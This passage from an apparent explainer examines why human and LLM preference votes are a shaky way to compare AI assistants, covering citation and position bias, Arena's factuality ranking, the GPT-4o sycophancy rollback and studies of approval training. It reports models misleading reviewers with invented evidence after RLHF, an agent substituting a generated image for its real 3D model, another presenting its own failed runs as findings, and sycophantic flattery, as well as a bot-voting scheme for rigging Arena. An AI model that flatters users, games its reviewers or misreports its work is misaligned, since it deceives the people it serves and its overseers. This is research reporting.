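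Citations can make an answer look trustworthy to people who never open them. Miroyan and colleagues analysed about 12,000 votes from spring 2025 and found that answers with more citations tended to win. They then had an LLM check about 800 conversations to see whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Irrelevant citations had almost the same weight as supporting ones (0.27 versus 0.29). In the style-control formula, either weight would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

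These are correlations, and a model that cites more pages may also have read more of them and written a better answer. In a separate test on Arena's ordinary text ranking, the researchers compared the same model with and without web search and hid the citations so that they wouldn't sway the vote. The version with search won 143 times and lost 156 times, with 245 ties, which isn't a significant difference.

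Researchers seem to treat citations differently from the public. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, based on the votes of 102 researchers who could look up the sources. An answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points when its citations were one standard deviation more varied, and fell by 3.5 points when it had one standard deviation more citations. In a set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training, the changes were a rise of 11.7 points and a fall of 6.5. These annotators also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

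The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of the number of citations while holding their variety constant. An answer that adds citations without adding variety mostly cites the same sources again, which would understandably annoy a researcher. A team comparing answers that contain citations can reduce the problem by having someone open the links first and mark which ones support the text.

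### Order of display

People may favour the answer they see first, or the one on the left. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. It found that these votes were biased towards the model on the left, but didn't publish the size of the bias. This is thin evidence for how much order affects human reviewers in general, but correcting for order takes so little effort that there is little reason to skip it.

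Suppose that reviewers would choose D over C 55% of the time if position didn't matter, and that being on the left adds five percentage points to a model's win rate. If D is always on the left, it wins 60% of the time. If D is on the left for half the messages, it wins 60% of those and 50% of the rest, so its overall win rate is the correct 55%. With only 60 messages, the software should put D on the left exactly 30 times, because tossing a coin for each message could easily put it there 35 times.

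If each variant appears equally often on the left and right, a careless reviewer who always picks the left-hand answer will give every variant a win rate of 50%. This result is unbiased, but it doesn't help the team choose between variants. The team can catch this by counting how often each reviewer chose the left-hand answer.

A team that already has unbalanced data can add a term for position to the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena did. The method dates to at least 1977, according to *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting position bias in LLM judges.

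### Knowing which model is which

A reviewer who expects a famous model to be better may read its answers more generously. Direct evidence on people who compare AI models is scarce, and the clearest figures come from LLM judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false labels shifted the judges' preferences by up to 50 percentage points. The name Claude raised an answer's scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model had written it. The paper notes that people also judge a text partly by its source, but human reviewers may react much less strongly to a model's name than LLM judges do.

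The standard remedy is blinding, which means hiding which model wrote each answer. A model may still name itself in its answer, so Arena filters out votes where this happens. Besides blinding, Scale AI lets users decline a comparison only before they see either answer, so that they can't skip the ones that turn out to be difficult.

Reviewers may also favour a familiar style. When Arena turned existing chats into comparisons, models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Users may have grown used to that style, or the new answer may have fitted the conversation better. The retailer's current assistant could have a similar advantage with staff who have used it for a year.

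### A stake in the result

A developer who has spent a month on variant D will want it to win, and will probably recognise its replies. There is little direct evidence of how much this changes individual verdicts. The nearest is the private testing on Arena that Singh and colleagues documented, but that concerns the scores companies publish. The retailer can reduce this bias by asking people who built none of the variants to review them, and by deciding how to count the verdicts before anyone sees them.

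Hiding the models' names wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat on a public site. Goedecke points out that AI companies run their own models and send the answers to Arena, so a company could pass those answers to bots, which would recognise them and vote for them. Goedecke considers it unclear whether any company is cheating, but would be surprised if none had thought of this method.

### Haste and fatigue

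Tired or hurried reviewers probably rely more on shortcuts, but experiments that measure how verdicts on AI answers change over a long session are hard to find. Study designs do suggest that researchers worry about fatigue. Hosking and colleagues showed their raters two answers at a time, expecting five to be tiring, and let nobody take part more than 200 times.

As an attention check, the researchers also included some answers to a different question. Raters scored these lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. Crowd workers recruited the same way still missed most of the factual errors. Attention checks can screen out people who click at random, but not people who read both answers and trust the more confident one.

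Fatigue is less of a problem on public sites, where most people vote only a few times. On Scale AI's app, users with fewer than 20 comparisons cast about 95% of the votes. Haste is harder to rule out. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Fatigue is a bigger concern for the retailer, because one reviewer may judge all 360 comparisons. Short sessions would help, and the team could repeat a few early pairs near the end, with the sides swapped, to see whether the reviewer still makes the same choices.

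### When reviewers disagree

Miroyan and colleagues asked three experts to judge 100 of the comparisons that users had voted on. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Two reviewers can agree 68% of the time for very different reasons. Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better and each person independently recognises it 80% of the time. Two people then agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), or 68% in total. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but one answer suits 80% of people and the other suits the remaining 20%. Two people chosen at random will again agree 68% of the time. The agreement rate therefore can't show whether reviewers are making errors or have different needs.

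Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on whether an answer contained factual errors was 0.64, but raters overlooked most of the errors and often agreed because they had missed the same ones.

Some disagreements between reviewers are easy to resolve. If two reviewers disagree about whether customers have 30 days to return a parcel, one of them is wrong, and checking the return policy will show which. If a reviewer chooses differently when shown the same pair of answers again, the choice was probably close to random. But if one reviewer consistently prefers brief answers and another consistently prefers detailed ones, more checking won't make them agree.

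It helps to ask about individual qualities as well as the winner. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven people compared answers in 21 cases on which LLM judges disagreed. Pairs of raters chose the same winner 57.6% of the time but agreed on 92.8% of questions about specific qualities, such as which answer was more detailed. The sample is tiny, and the researchers picked cases likely to divide people. Still, the raters mostly saw the same differences between the answers and disagreed about which ones mattered.

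When customers' needs differ, the choice of reviewers can decide the winner. Suppose that 70% of first-time customers prefer D because it explains every step, but only 35% of regular customers do. D's win rate is 52.5% if the panel has equal numbers of each, but 45.5% if only 30% of the panel are first-time customers, so C wins. D needs first-time customers to make up more than about 43% of the panel to win. The retailer should match the panel to its actual customers, or report the two groups separately and consider giving each its own variant.

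Public voters may not resemble a product's customers. On Scale AI's app, 89% of users had a college degree and the median age was 31. These users are spread across the world and mostly ask everyday questions, so their votes may be a reasonable guide for a general chatbot but a poorer one for an assistant that helps pensioners with heating bills.

Experts are better able to catch mistakes, but they don't share a single standard either. Among the 102 researchers whose votes Hou and colleagues studied, length had no significant effect. In the smaller set of 169 comparisons, answers longer by one standard deviation were 21.4 points more likely to win. All 169 pairs came from the same two models, and the analysis didn't control for which model wrote each answer. If one model was both wordier and better, some of the effect of its quality would be counted as an effect of length.

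Experts may also want different things from customers. A refund specialist may prefer a reply that covers every exception, while a customer wants to know whether the money is coming. The retailer could have its specialists reject replies that misstate the policy, then let customers choose among the rest. It should still count how often each variant's replies are rejected, because customers won't see those replies and could otherwise pick a variant that makes serious mistakes.

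## Do people pick the answer that is correct?

Suppose a customer wants to return opened headphones, which the retailer doesn't allow. Variant C politely says no, and variant D warmly promises a full refund. A reviewer who knows the policy may still pick D because its tone is nicer. The remedies from the previous section can help with this, such as style control or checking each reply against the policy before choosing. A reviewer who has never seen the policy may also pick D, because they can't tell that it's wrong. Making both replies equally plain wouldn't help this reviewer, who still wouldn't know which one is correct.

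Errors that reviewers miss can change which model wins, even if the reviewers' taste stays the same. Suppose D makes a factual error in 20% of its replies and C in 5%, and reviewers choose D 55% of the time on style alone. If they notice every error and reject the reply that contains it, D wins 46% of comparisons. If they notice a quarter of the errors, D wins 53%. For C to win, reviewers have to notice about 58% of the errors. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment noticed a much smaller share in answers with a normal tone.

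### Why errors become harder to see

A reviewer can check every sentence of two short replies about a parcel in five minutes. If each model has written a 20-page market report, five minutes is barely enough to read the summaries, and the reviewer has to assume that the rest of each report supports its summary.

Some work also looks finished when it isn't. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design task in which GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture should have shown the 3D model that GPT-5.5 had built, but it came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Someone comparing pictures side by side would have missed this problem, which was obvious in the 3D file.

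More time doesn't help if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge the answer. As models improve, more reviewers lack that knowledge, including experts working slightly outside their field. The remaining errors also tend to be subtler and so harder to find.

### Training a model to win approval

Reviewers may have even more trouble picking the correct answer if the developer trained the model to please people like them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices and then adjust the chatbot to get higher scores from it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

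In their reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. None of the participants knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

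The researchers ran the reading task with two reward models. For programming, they had too little human data to train a reward model. Students in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval from people who had judged similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
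| Reading | Predicted preference of Chatbot Arena voters | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the models' outputs more often after RLHF, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the first reading experiment, people misjudged 58.5% of the outputs after RLHF, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, because people used their full three minutes in the reading task whether the outputs came from before or after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs the models wrote after RLHF.

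After RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more believable invented evidence. One reviewer cited made-up statistics from the model as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of the students' tests. One such program passed only 27% of the official tests. The version from before RLHF passed 58%, and it had clearer code and an error that was easier to find.

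The experiment is limited evidence about today's models. Its models were tiny by current standards, and reviewers judged one output at a time. Seeing two contradictory answers might have made them more suspicious. Wen and colleagues also trained models to match the answer key, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding apparent correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

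### Arena's check of two million claims

More recent evidence comes from models and prompts that people actually use. Arena said that voters rarely have time to check facts, so in July 2026 it added a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy.

To build it, Arena picked comparisons at random and split each answer into separate claims. It kept only the claims that were objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. A claim about the default setting of a function in a programming library qualifies, but not an opinion about the president or a detail from a made-up story. AI agents then searched the web for evidence and estimated the probability that each claim was true.

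The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. A bigger gap makes it a clearer win, according to this formula:

factual result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b) / T))

Here a and b are the average probabilities for the two answers. T is a constant that Arena chose so that the factual results vary as much as human votes do. Equal averages give 0.5, which is a tie. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when they are true overall and loses when they are false, so a model never loses for making no checkable claims. If neither answer makes any, Arena counts only the vote.

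Arena checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 comparisons on its text site, and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 comparisons on its search site:

| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims that were true | 87% | 89% |

Even with 87% of claims true, many answers contain a false one. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have no false ones about half the time (0.87⁵). A search answer with ten claims, each 89% likely to be true, would have none about 31% of the time (0.89¹⁰). The true figures are probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in bad answers. Even so, someone comparing two such search answers has about 20 claims to assess, of which about two are false on average.

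Across models, preference scores and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation, so a model's place in the preference ranking is a poor guide to its accuracy. The correlation can be weak even if voters care about facts, because they also care whether an answer is clear and useful, while the factuality score only measures whether its claims are true. A model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but annoys voters. A long, detailed answer can win votes for being thorough while also containing more errors. The correlation also compares whole models, so it can't show how often voters picked the less accurate of two answers.

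### The composite score

Arena combines the two kinds of result by fitting one set of Bradley–Terry scores to both. The program looks for the scores that minimise this total (plus a small penalty that discourages extreme scores):

total misfit = (1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factual results

The misfit is larger when the scores make the recorded results less probable. The weight w defaults to 25%, so votes count three times as much as facts.

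Suppose there are only two models, and A wins 60% of the votes but averages 0.40 in the factual comparisons. The combined result is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 0.55. On Arena's scale, A's lead falls from about 70 points to 35. A would lose its lead only if its factual average fell to 0.20.

When Arena gave facts more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply, and most open-source models also lost points. OpenAI was the only company whose flagship models steadily improved in both preference and factuality. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models remained its most factual. These results date from July 2026, so they don't cover Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the text ranking in November.

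Arena chose the 25% weight as a compromise, to keep inaccurate models from the top without losing what votes show about usefulness (*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026). It warns that its checks are more pedantic than most people. Many users would prefer a detailed answer that is 90% true to a very short one that is entirely true, unless the stakes were extremely high. For refund promises, the retailer might reasonably want a much higher weight on facts.

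The composite ranking depends on AI models to check the facts, and these can also make mistakes, perhaps the same ones as the models they check. Arena therefore calibrates the checkers' estimates by comparing them with a set of claims whose truth it has already verified and adjusting them to match. For example, if only 80% of the claims that checkers rate as 90% likely to be true are true, Arena lowers an estimate of 90% to 80%.

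Calibration works well when checkers are too confident overall, but less well when their errors affect some models more than others. If the checkers tend to accept one company's mistakes, the average can still be correct while that company's score is too high. (A later section covers whether models favour related models.) Arena also argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. That seems plausible for claims with good evidence online, and a person can look up a disputed claim separately.

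Web checks also miss false claims about what happened during a conversation. Arena gives the example of a model that says it ran tests when it ran none. The retailer's equivalent would be a model that tells a customer "I've cancelled your order" when the order is still on its way. Someone would have to check the order system to catch that error.

### Rankings on questions with known answers

Preference and accuracy agree much better when every question has one right answer. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, ICML 2026) ranked between 10 and 27 models on each of five tests, including MMLU-Pro, a large set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. It ranked the models once by accuracy and once by Bradley–Terry scores from pairwise verdicts. Five LLM judges gave the verdicts, so the study is only indirect evidence about people.

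On four of the five tests, the two rankings ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently. Correcting for style and for judges' preference for their own answers made little difference. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, a weak judge put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order when it marked each answer right or wrong separately, but only 20% when it compared answers in pairs.

A judge that often misjudges individual answers can still rank models correctly if its mistakes are random. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 60%. When only one of them is right, the judge picks the right answer 65% of the time. When both are right or both are wrong, it guesses. A then wins about 51.5% of comparisons. If the judge always picked the right answer when only one was right, A would win 55%. By the earlier formula for 80% power, it takes about 8,700 comparisons to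 show that A is ahead with the first judge and about 780 with the second. Extra comparisons wouldn't have helped in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because people's mistakes favoured the models trained with RLHF.

In about 60% of the pairs that Remeli and Hardt studied, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges relied on superficial cues. For instance, repetitive text in the answers shifted one side's chance of winning from 81% to 29%, but it had no such effect when only one answer was right. Rankings based only on the pairs with equal correctness still resembled the accuracy ranking, though less closely, so some of the superficial cues probably reflected real ability.

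The kinds of questions asked help explain the contrast with Arena's weak correlation. People comparing answers to an exam question have little to judge besides correctness, whereas Arena's visitors ask for anything from code to bedtime stories. The retailer's messages fall between the two. Its reviewers are more likely to pick the better variant on questions with a definite answer, such as how long customers have to return a parcel, provided the reviewers have the policy in front of them.

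### What careful experts catch

Experts who grade work from their own jobs can find problems that a quick comparison would miss. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models tasks its own staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes two different failures from that round. Claude Fable 5.1 made a graphic so crowded that it was hard to read, although it had seen many examples of Epoch's style. The problem was obvious next to the simple chart by an Epoch designer. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader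 comparing two polished reports could easily have accepted this finding, because spotting the mistake required checking how the experiment was set up.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November results met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark results. The October leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. A team that looked only at the index would have known which models were strongest, but not that someone would have to correct their work.

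The experts' own answers need checking too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers doubted that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, because they covered so many specialities. Where they could, the researchers converted the answers to numbers so that a program could check them without an LLM judge.

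At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. The researchers went back to the experts who had contributed those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, all of Astra's answers to these problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. No model solved the remaining problem, whose intended solution involved bending the wording of the question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found faulty evaluations when experts re-graded answers to leading physics tests.

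Such cases become more common as models improve. For example, suppose an expert's answer is right 95% of the time and a model's is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two answers differ, the model is right about 70% of the time, so a marker who always trusts the expert would be wrong in most of those cases.

Chandra and colleagues could find the errors because they had numbers to compare with the answer key, and they looked again when the two didn't match. A reviewer who prefers the wrong answer gets no such warning. The retailer can create one by looking for messages where C and D state different facts, such as a 14-day and a 30-day return period, and having a specialist check those before anyone votes. If both variants contradict the retailer's answer sheet, the specialist should check whether the sheet is out of date before marking them both wrong.

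## What happened when developers relied on what people liked?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had preferred in tests, then withdrew it because it flattered people. That same month, Meta advertised a high Arena score for a version of Llama 4 tuned to please voters, but the version it released ranked far lower.

### The ChatGPT update that users preferred

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data.

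Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe how the company chose the update. Engineers created many versions and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, called HH, and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour also looked good.

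The warning came from staff who try out each new model before launch, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says this testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results and happy users, and it released HH.

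OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, the model also fuelled people's anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version from March, which took about 24 hours. That version was also too sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

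This case counts against relying on either users' approval or automated tests. On average, users in the A/B test preferred the worse model. The automated tests missed the fault because none of the ones OpenAI ran before launches tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The people who noticed something were experienced testers who spent a long time with the model and could say more than which answer they liked.

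One good warning doesn't prove that these testers are reliable, because they may also object to updates that turn out fine. It is also hard to know what to do about a model that "felt" off. OpenAI could have turned the objection into a test, for example by writing 100 prompts in which users describe bad plans and counting how often HH and the previous version praised them. (A later section covers what to record when a tester objects.)

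OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is testers' impressions.

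### The Llama 4 that ranked second

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, missed this at first and had to add a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4*.

Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and tested the released version. By 12 April, the released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version's long, emoji-filled answers don't seem to explain the whole gap, because style control moved it only from second to fifth. Voters may also have liked its cheerful tone, or its answers may have been better in other ways. Many models had similar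 scores, so even a modest drop in score could lower a model's rank by many places.

The released model ranked low on Arena but scored about the same as GPT-4o on a set of standard tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. On another test, with questions about stories of 120,000 tokens, it answered 28.1% correctly, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone choosing a model to read long contracts would have learned more from that test than from either Arena rank.

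In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies to prevent similar confusion. For scores published before a model's release, Arena (2026) now requires the developer to release the same model, publicly commit to doing so within two weeks of the score, and give Arena access for at least 30 days. Meta denied training its models on test questions and blamed early reports of uneven quality on services that were still setting the models up.

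OpenAI released the model it had tested, but the test couldn't reveal the fault. Meta advertised a score that came from a different model than the one it released. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had also tried 27 private variants on Arena before the release, which gave it many chances to learn what voters liked.

### How a weak preference grows

A slight preference for agreeable answers can change a model a lot if the developer selects for it repeatedly. Suppose some of the retailer's customers ask, "I have 60 days to return this, right?" when the limit is 30. At first, the assistant agrees with 10% of them. In each round, the team generates two replies to every such message, has a reviewer choose one and trains the assistant on the chosen replies. When one reply agrees and the other corrects the customer, reviewers choose the agreeable one 60% of the time because it sounds friendlier.

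If p is the share of replies that wrongly agree, and the assistant learns to copy the winners exactly, the share after the next round is:

new share = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both replies agree with the customer, so an agreeable reply wins whatever the reviewer does. The second covers pairs with one reply of each kind. Starting from 10%, the first round gives 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.6, or 11.8%. Later rounds work the same way:

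| Rounds of selection | Replies that wrongly agree | Win rate against the original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 12% | 50.2% |
| 5 | 22% | 51.2% |
| 10 | 43% | 53.3% |
| 20 | 85% | 57.5% |

The reviewers only chose between pairs of replies. Nobody asked them about an assistant that confirms 85% of customers' mistakes about the return policy, though they would surely object to one.

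More side-by-side comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem either. Each new version wins at most 50.5% of comparisons with the previous one, and it takes about 78,000 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split. Comparing the latest version with the original would make the latest one look better. The team could find the problem by sending each version 100 messages containing this mistake and counting how often it wrongly agrees. The count would rise from about 10 at the start to 43 after ten rounds.

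Selection can also remove a fault. If reviewers knew the policy and chose the correction 60% of the time, the share of wrong agreements would fall from 10% to about 1% in ten rounds.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this result for chatbots trained with a reward model. In their idealised version of the training, the chance of each response changes like this:

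new chance = old chance × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is how strongly the training favours high rewards, and Z is a constant that makes the chances add up to 100%. Training makes the model agree with a user's false belief more often if e^(β × reward) is higher on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high rewards can be enough to cause this.

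To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions.

The researchers then had a chatbot write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On prompts where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, generating more responses made the chosen one more likely to repeat the user's mistake, while on the other prompts it made this less likely.

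Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop such agreement from increasing, but they haven't tested it in training, and using it would require a reliable way to detect the agreement. They also suspect that sycophancy grows faster when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may hold the false belief. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings and Arena's votes both come from the person who wrote the prompt. The idea is untested, but it is a reason for the retailer to include reviewers who didn't write the messages.

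### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a developer trains models to win an audience's approval. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, an LLM playing 20 people compared two texts. El and Zou trained the models on the text that most of the audience preferred, and in one version also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

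In that version, the trained models beat the originals in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and task. GPT-4o then checked the texts for problems:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
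| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training.

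El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts. The count rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, which is too large a rise to be chance. Most of the other changes are small enough that they could be chance. In Qwen's sales pitches, for example, misleading claims rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, while the win rate barely moved. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

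The audience's preferences carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original version's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. Participants didn't know about that judgement, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches.

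Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Those who had discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They felt 25% more "in the right" than those who had talked to the critical chatbot, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", so many probably didn't notice the flattery.

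However, each person saw only one kind of reply, either flattering or disapproving, and people may have disliked the criticism more than they liked the flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not include neutral replies because they found that people often took them as approval.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with three chatbots, labelled A, B and C. All three used the same underlying model, but one agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When the researchers asked which chatbot people would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

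People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A team may therefore get a different winner by asking "Which would you rather talk to?" than by asking "Which gave better advice?"

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would let users choose among several personalities. Ibrahim and colleagues' result suggests that this won't do much to reduce sycophancy, because many people will choose a sycophantic personality. Developers also have a commercial reason to offer one. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included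 increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### What a single choice can't show

When people choose between two answers, they show which one they want at that moment, but their choice can't reveal whether the advice will work out, whether they will get tired of the praise, or how weeks of praise might affect them.

To study longer use, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The researchers asked those with a chatbot to have 12 conversations about personal matters. They chose topics involving questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep, because agreement could do harm there.

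Throughout the three weeks, people rated the sycophantic chatbot as more understanding and helpful than the neutral one. But those who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

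These effects are small. People in the sycophantic group didn't spend less time with others, and three weeks is too short to tell whether the effects would grow or fade. Still, anyone who looked only at the ratings after each conversation would have picked the sycophantic chatbot.

A longer test helps only if it measures something besides approval. People who tried HH came back more often, but people may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have become dependent on it. Averages can also hide rare but serious problems. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, though this doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused them. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include only about seven such people, too few to noticeably change an average rating.

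The retailer has an outcome that is easier to measure. A customer who is wrongly told they can return opened headphones will be pleased at first, but angry a week later when the warehouse sends them back. The retailer could randomly assign customers to C or D and check after a month how many had to write again about the same problem or dispute a refund.

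## How closely does an LLM judge match the human choice?

The retailer can't wait a month, or ask a reviewer for days of work, after every change to its assistant's instructions. An LLM judge is a good substitute if it usually picks the reply the reviewer would, or at least the same overall winner.

### How a judge compares two answers

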